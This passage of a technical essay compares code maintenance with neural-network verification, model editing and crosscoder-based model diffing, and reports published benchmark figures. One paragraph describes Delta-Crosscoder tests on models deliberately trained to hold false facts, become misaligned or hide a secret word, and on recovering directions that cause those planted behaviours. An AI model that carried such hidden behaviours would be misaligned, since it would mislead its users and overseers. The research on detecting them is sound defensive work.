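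This is the best feature of the plan, but it relies on a complete specification, because any behavior the specification leaves out depends on how faithful the extraction is. Vehicle's antibiotic specification, for example, allows doses too small to work. If a program extracted from the antibiotic network differed from the network on one patient in ten, those patients might get such doses despite a valid proof.

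### Writing the code directly

In Tegmark and Omohundro's other route, an AI system might write out what it knows as code, which would avoid extraction. People can similarly write down how objects fall under gravity, even though they can't inspect their own brains. In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro worried that this might require an AI system about as capable as a person, in which case it would come too late to make such systems safe.

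AI systems have since written proofs about production code, including the library that Signal uses, so this route is much further along than extraction. But in those cases people already knew what the functions should compute and how to program them. A model that reliably recognises dogs may be no better than a person at writing down how it recognises them.

Where a network must be kept, Tegmark and Omohundro would require a proof that each action it recommends is safe. A robot could use a network to recognise dogs while verified code limits its speed near anything that moves. The speed limit would hold even if the network mistook a dog for a cushion, provided other sensors detected the movement. Proving that the limit prevents injuries would also require a model of the robot and its surroundings, which is the difficulty ARIA's programme faces.

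If a task has a short program and a clear specification, AI systems can increasingly write the code without first training a network for it. Extracting programs from trained networks would be most valuable when training discovers an algorithm that neither people nor language models know. Michaud and colleagues name this as a possible advantage of MIPS. So far, the programs recovered by MIPS and by Huang and colleagues all do things that programmers already knew how to do.

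## Which operations carry over from code to networks

Nobody can yet turn most trained networks into readable code, so engineers have to maintain them as networks. To maintain code, programmers state requirements, combine parts, trace faults, change one behaviour at a time, compare versions and reuse old proofs after a change. Each operation has a counterpart for networks, but some counterparts are much weaker than others.

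### Stating a requirement

A requirement for code can mention anything that has a name in the program, and it can call the same function twice. For the antibiotic device, a doctor might want a patient with more of the drug in the blood never to get a larger dose, if everything else is equal:

if c₁ ≤ c₂, then dose(c₁) ≥ dose(c₂).

For a network, the nearest operation is a query to a verifier. VNN-LIB 1.0, the standard query language, cannot express the dose rule, because a query describes one network running on one input and the rule compares two runs. Cordeiro and colleagues note that the language also cannot express relations between two networks, such as a compressed version giving the same answers as the original, or conditions on units inside a network. The verifier only checks whether some input meets the query's conditions, so to prove a property for every input, the query's author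 has to negate it by hand. Robustness can be stated in one line of mathematics, but the query for a small image is a couple of thousand lines long because it treats each pixel separately.

Cordeiro and colleagues argue that these problems concern programming languages more than verification algorithms. Engineers currently write a property once for training and again for verification, and researchers have found discrepancies between the two versions even for robustness. None of the eight tools they compare has all five features they want: an exact meaning, a solution to the embedding gap, guarantees about the network that actually runs, certificates, and support for training.

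Their ideal is a single language for the data, the training, the network and the requirements, with dependent types, which can contain values. The compiler could then check a type such as "ten numbers between 0 and 1" and reject any program not proved to produce such numbers. They admit that this language would have to compete with established tools, and that checking such detailed types efficiently is still difficult.

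Their more realistic proposal keeps the existing tools but gives each one a formal interface stating exactly what it accepts and guarantees. Ideally, each tool would also supply a certificate. Languages such as SPARK and Eiffel already let programmers attach similar contracts to functions. CAISAR, a platform for checking AI systems, is a step in this direction. It lets one specification refer to several networks and a dataset, and translates that specification for many verifiers.

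### What VNN-LIB 2.0 adds

*VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) removes several of these limits. A query can now declare several networks, each with any number of inputs and outputs, and can refer to the output of a hidden layer. For the dose rule, an engineer declares the network twice, marks the second declaration `equal-to` the first, and writes conditions that relate the two doses. Previously, engineers had to merge the copies into one file, so they verified a different file from the one they deployed, and the verifier could not share results between copies.

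Each declaration also gives the type of number, such as 32-bit floating point. Many verifiers ignore rounding, and to use one of them the author has to choose a special type, `real`, and so explicitly accept that the result may not hold for the network that runs.

A VNN-LIB query is now defined exactly as the question of whether the given networks have inputs that satisfy all the conditions at once. The answer depends on the function each network file computes, but the ONNX file format still has no formal definition. Roy and colleagues therefore specify what such a definition would have to provide, including the types of number, the function computed at each output, and the rules for arithmetic and comparison. They call a definition that provides these a network theory, and they define VNN-LIB for any network theory, so if ONNX changes, only the theory has to change.

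The complete standard is written in the proof assistant Agda, which checks that the standard's grammar, types and meaning fit together. This check does not show that any verifier follows the standard. A query about an actual ONNX file also won't have a fully defined meaning until someone writes the network theory for ONNX.

The standard comes with a C++ library, also usable from Python and Julia, that reads queries and checks their types. According to Roy and colleagues, the teams behind several leading verifiers have committed to supporting the standard, though the paper does not name them. A verifier can declare that it accepts only single-network queries, so "support" may not include the new features. Roy and colleagues planned to use VNN-LIB 2.0 benchmarks in VNN-COMP 2026. The language still has no standard format for certificates, and tools such as Vehicle still have to convert metres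 into network inputs.

### Combining parts and tracing faults

Programmers can combine functions safely if each has a contract, and this can work for networks too. Take the imperfect maximum network from earlier, with weights of 0.98 and −1.01 in its first unit. Its contract is that, for inputs between 0 and 10, its output is never above the larger number and never more than 0.3 below it. Suppose an engineer uses copies of it to find the largest of eight numbers in a knockout tournament. There are three rounds, so the engineer can conclude from the contract that the result is at most 0.9 too low, without examining the whole tournament.

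This is easy because a person designed the tournament. Vehicle similarly uses a contract for a whole network inside a larger program. But the layers within a trained network have no contracts, and calculating bounds for each layer separately produces the structureless errors that made compact proofs useless.

A programmer traces a fault in code by rerunning the program in a debugger. Circuit tracing is the nearest equivalent for networks, but its graphs leave part of the computation unexplained. Rerunning a network can also give different results on different machines, because they may round differently or use different algorithms for the same layer. Cordeiro and colleagues cite a 6% difference in accuracy for a whole image-recognition system, including the camera and image processing. An engineer may therefore be unable to reproduce a fault that a user saw on another device.

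### Changing one fact

Suppose a program stores people's native languages in a table. A programmer can correct one entry with

`native_language["Danielle Darrieux"] = "English"`

When a programmer changes an entry in a lookup table, every part of the program that looks up that entry gets the new value, and all other entries stay the same. A change to code can break something elsewhere, but the programmer can search for every place that uses the table.

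The corresponding operation on a language model is model editing, which tries to change one fact without retraining the whole model. The most common methods, such as ROME and MEMIT, change a layer's table of weights, W. When the model reads a name, the layer receives a pattern of numbers k, called a key, and outputs the pattern Wk. The method first finds an output m that would make the model answer "English" instead of "French". It then adds a correction to W so that k produces m. The simplest correction is

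Δ = (m − Wk)kᵀ/(k · k).

For another fact with key j, this changes the layer's output by

(j · k)/(k · k) × (m − Wk).

The other fact does not change if the keys are at right angles, but if k is (1, 0) and j is (0.6, 0.8), it receives 60% of the correction. A layer with 1,000 inputs can have at most 1,000 keys at right angles to one another, and a language model stores far more facts than that. Practical methods therefore choose the correction to reduce this interference. AlphaEdit, for example, avoids directions used by a sample of other facts.

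Earlier papers reported that about 96% of model edits worked. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, tested six editing methods on questions that Llama-2-7b-chat had answered wrongly, and found that on average only 38.5% of the edits worked. Much of the difference came from how researchers had run the earlier tests. They had fed the model the correct words as it answered, and had cut off its answer at the length of the correct one, which hid any errors that came after. One edited model, for example, correctly answered "April 1st" but went on to say that April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd. When Yang and colleagues let Llama-3-8B finish its answers, the success rate of the editing method MEMIT fell from 88.6% to 46.1%.

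Real models would need many edits, so Yang and colleagues also made 1,000 edits one after another. These are the results for Llama-3-8B:

| Method | Success of a single edit | Success after 1,000 edits | Unrelated answers preserved after 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 56.0% | 22.9% | 0.4% |
| ROME | 69.1% | 0.1% | 0% |
| MEMIT | 64.9% | 0% | 0% |
| WISE | 12.1% | 7.2% | 10.4% |
| GRACE | 1.8% | 2.2% | 100% |

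WISE and GRACE store the new facts in extra memory next to the original weights. GRACE did no damage, but the model almost never used the new facts. MEMIT did better when it made all 1,000 edits at once, but no method tested in batches reached 30%.

Even a successful edit may not usefully change the knowledge stored in a model. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (Liu, Xu et al., 2025) tested nine editing methods, making 2,000 edits with each. After editing with MEMIT, Llama-3-8B completed sentences like "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with the new answer 98.2% of the time, but it also gave that answer 69.4% of the time when the sentence ended in "is not". On another dataset the figures were 77.5% and 6.2%, so the problem depends heavily on the facts and wording.

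In a second test, which avoids negation, Liu and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-7B whether the edited statements were true. After MEMIT's edits, the model completed 93.4% of the sentences with the new answer but judged only 37.3% of the statements correctly, where guessing would give 50%. Liu and colleagues suspect that the edit links a name to a word without changing the fact. In the program above, by contrast, comparing the table entry with "English" would succeed immediately.

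Another difficulty is that an edit should change some related facts but not others. If someone edits the team a footballer plays for, the league may have to change too, but the player's nationality should not. In *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured wanted and unwanted changes for five methods on GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion weights. On average, 62.5% of the facts that should have changed did so correctly, but the rate of unwanted changes to other facts was 64.7%.

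Editing a fact about politics can also change a model's output on an unrelated subject, such as music. Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, tried to predict such side effects before editing. They compared the activation patterns of pairs of facts at one layer, then edited one fact in each pair and measured how much the model's output for the other changed. Across three models and five editing methods, the rank correlation between the similarity of the activations and the size of the side effect was about 0.70 to 0.92. They chose the 1,000 pairs to cover a wide range of side effects, which makes a high correlation easier to obtain. But their measure predicted the side effects much better than an older one on the same pairs.

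### Comparing two versions

A comparison tool for code lists every line that differs between two versions. An engineer learns very little from comparing two files of weights, because further training can change nearly every number and, as with the maximum network, different weights can compute the same function. Repeating the same training on different platforms may not reproduce the network. Cordeiro and colleagues cite a case in which accuracy differed by 2.9%.

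Model diffing compares the internal features of two networks, usually a model before and after fine-tuning. One tool, the crosscoder, learns a single dictionary of features for both models. Each feature has one direction in the original model and another in the fine-tuned model. If both directions have substantial norms, the models share the feature. If the norm in the original is close to zero, the feature appears to be new.

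*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) describes two ways a crosscoder can make a concept falsely appear new in the fine-tuned model. Training penalises extra directions, so the crosscoder may set a direction in the original model to zero even though that model uses it. The crosscoder may also represent a concept with one feature in the fine-tuned model and a combination of others in the original. A code comparison tool makes a similar mistake when it reports the pieces of a split function as new code.

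Narrow fine-tuning is especially hard to study because it leaves most of the model nearly unchanged, and an ordinary crosscoder mostly learns what the versions share. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) changed the training to emphasise directions that differ between versions. They tested it on ten models, with 1 to 9 billion weights, that researchers had trained to behave in unusual ways. Some had learned false facts, some had become broadly misaligned after narrow training, and others had picked up traits from apparently unrelated data or played a game with a secret word.

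The method found directions that caused the planted behaviours, and the team could use them to reduce those behaviours. It did better than other methods based on sparse autoencoders but only matched methods without them. The team knew the behaviours in advance, so these tests do not show how much model diffing would miss.

Crosscoders can even compare models with different designs. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compares Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, using 100 million pairs of activations for matching pieces of text. When a feature seems to explain a difference in behaviour, the researchers strengthen or weaken it to test whether it does. Two independently written programs are also difficult to match, since nearly everything would differ in a line-by-line comparison.

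### Reusing a proof after a change

When a programmer speeds up the remainder function, only the proof about that function may need to be redone. Proofs about the rest of the program remain valid because they rely only on the function's contract.

Modular verification carries over to networks when the whole network is treated as one component. In Vehicle's example of a car steered by a neural network, an engineer who retrains the network doesn't have to redo the proof that the car stays on the road, but Marabou has to verify the new network from the beginning.

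Sometimes the old verification can still help. Suppose an engineer has proved that the exact maximum network returns 10 whenever a is 10 and b is between 0 and 10. Compression then changes the first unit from ReLU(a − b) to ReLU(0.98a − 1.01b). The number going into the ReLU falls by

0.02a + 0.01b,

which is at most 0.3, and a ReLU never enlarges a difference. The compressed network's output is therefore at least 9.7. If the requirement is 9.5, the engineer can reuse the old proof and needs no new search. If it is 9.8, the old proof isn't enough, and the earlier counterexample at b = 9 rules the requirement out.

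The two networks have to be analysed together to get this result. Taken separately, the old unit's output lies between 0 and 10 and the new one's between 0 and 9.8, so all we could conclude is that they differ by at most 10. VNN-LIB 2.0 has a declaration for this purpose:

`(declare-network old (declare-input X real [2]) (declare-output Y real [1]))`

`(declare-network new (isomorphic-to old) (declare-input U real [2]) (declare-output V real [1]))`

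`(assert (== X[0] U[0]))`

`(assert (== X[1] U[1]))`

`(assert (> (- Y[0] V[0]) 0.3))`

Given this and lines that set the ranges of a and b, the verifier checks whether the new output can be more than 0.3 below the old one. `isomorphic-to` means that the networks have the same graph but may have different weights, so the verifier can apply what it learns about a unit in one network to the matching unit in the other. Roy and colleagues list retraining and quantisation, which stores weights with fewer digits, as uses for this. They expect it to make verification drastically more efficient but report no measurements.

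Compression can also make reuse harder. If it removes units, the graphs no longer match. Quantised networks often calculate with whole numbers, and Cordeiro and colleagues explain that these networks need fundamentally different methods from those in mainstream verifiers such as Marabou. VNN-LIB 2.0 does not allow comparisons between different types of number. If the compressed network's outputs have a new type, the person writing the specification has to treat both networks as real-valued, which ignores the rounding that quantisation introduces.

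Retraining may change the weights so much that the old proof no longer provides a useful bound. An experiment could test this by retraining a verified network by increasing amounts and measuring how much verification time the old proof saves each time.

### The operations side by side

| Operation | What makes it work in code | Nearest operation on a network | What breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| State a requirement | Named quantities and a language with an exact meaning | A query about inputs and outputs | Someone has to translate raw numbers, and many tasks have no exact requirement |
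| Combine parts | A contract for each function | A contract for the whole network | Layers and units inside have no contracts |
| Find the cause of a fault | Source code that lists every step | Circuit tracing and interventions | Graphs leave out steps, and faults may not recur on another machine |
| Change one behaviour | One definition, and a way to find everything that uses it | Model editing | Other facts change, and the new fact may work only in some sentences |
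| Compare two versions | A complete list of changed lines | Model diffing, or a proof that outputs stay close | Diffing can miss or invent changes, and proofs are limited to networks that verifiers can handle |
| Reuse a proof | Contracts that stay the same when code changes | Keep the surrounding proof and verify the new network | Little of the old verification may apply after retraining |

### Immature tools or missing parts?

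One explanation for these failures is that the tools are immature and a common language would close much of the gap. The dose rule supports this, because engineers can write it in VNN-LIB 2.0 but could not in VNN-LIB 1.0, even though the networks did not change. TorchLean's shared graph also removes some of the errors that come from moving a network between tools.

Recent progress in model editing supports the same conclusion. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) studies a normalisation step used in long series of edits. Performance collapses immediately without this step. When it is used, early edits make later ones more stable, because successive corrections become nearly perpendicular and stay limited in size. In *Beyond Hard Writes and Rigid Preservation* (2026), a new method made 10,000 edits to Llama-3-8B and preserved more of the model's general abilities than AlphaEdit did. The collapse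 after 1,000 edits was therefore at least partly caused by the editing methods used.

This progress is uneven, though. The method in *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) beat its competitors for up to 20 successive edits on Llama-3.1-8B, but its overall score fell from 67.3% at 20 edits to 59.2% at 40. A model can also keep working after thousands of edits and still fail Liu and colleagues' true-or-false test. *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (2025) adds that an edited model may begin with the new answer and then return to the old one, so the paper counts an edit as successful only if the old answer does not appear.

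The other explanation is that trained networks lack the separable parts that these operations need. The best evidence is that Baser and colleagues could predict side effects from the unedited network. The prediction worked for all five editing methods, so the side effects can't be due only to a flaw in one of them. Huang and colleagues also found more unwanted changes where the facts to be preserved lay close together, though they describe this as a correlation, not a proven cause.

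A common language would not separate those facts. VNN-LIB 2.0 lets an engineer refer to 128 numbers in a hidden layer, but the engineer still has to find out what they mean. A common language also would not remove the exponential worst-case running time of verification, which neither explanation accounts for.

The evidence suggests that the difficulties engineers face at a network's boundary, where they state requirements and connect the network to other code, come more from immature tools than from missing parts. Missing parts seem to be the larger cause inside the network, where engineers edit facts, trace faults and compare features.

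But networks can have clear parts. The handmade maximum network does, and MIPS found a separate carry bit in a network that had learned to add. Code can also lack clear parts if nobody does what Flint calls factorization. One way to test the explanations is to train two networks to the same accuracy, one with a penalty that encourages separate parts, and edit the same facts in both with the same method. If the edits caused far fewer side effects in the network with separate parts, that would favour the second explanation. If they caused about as many in both networks, and a better editing method reduced them equally, the tools would be the more likely cause.
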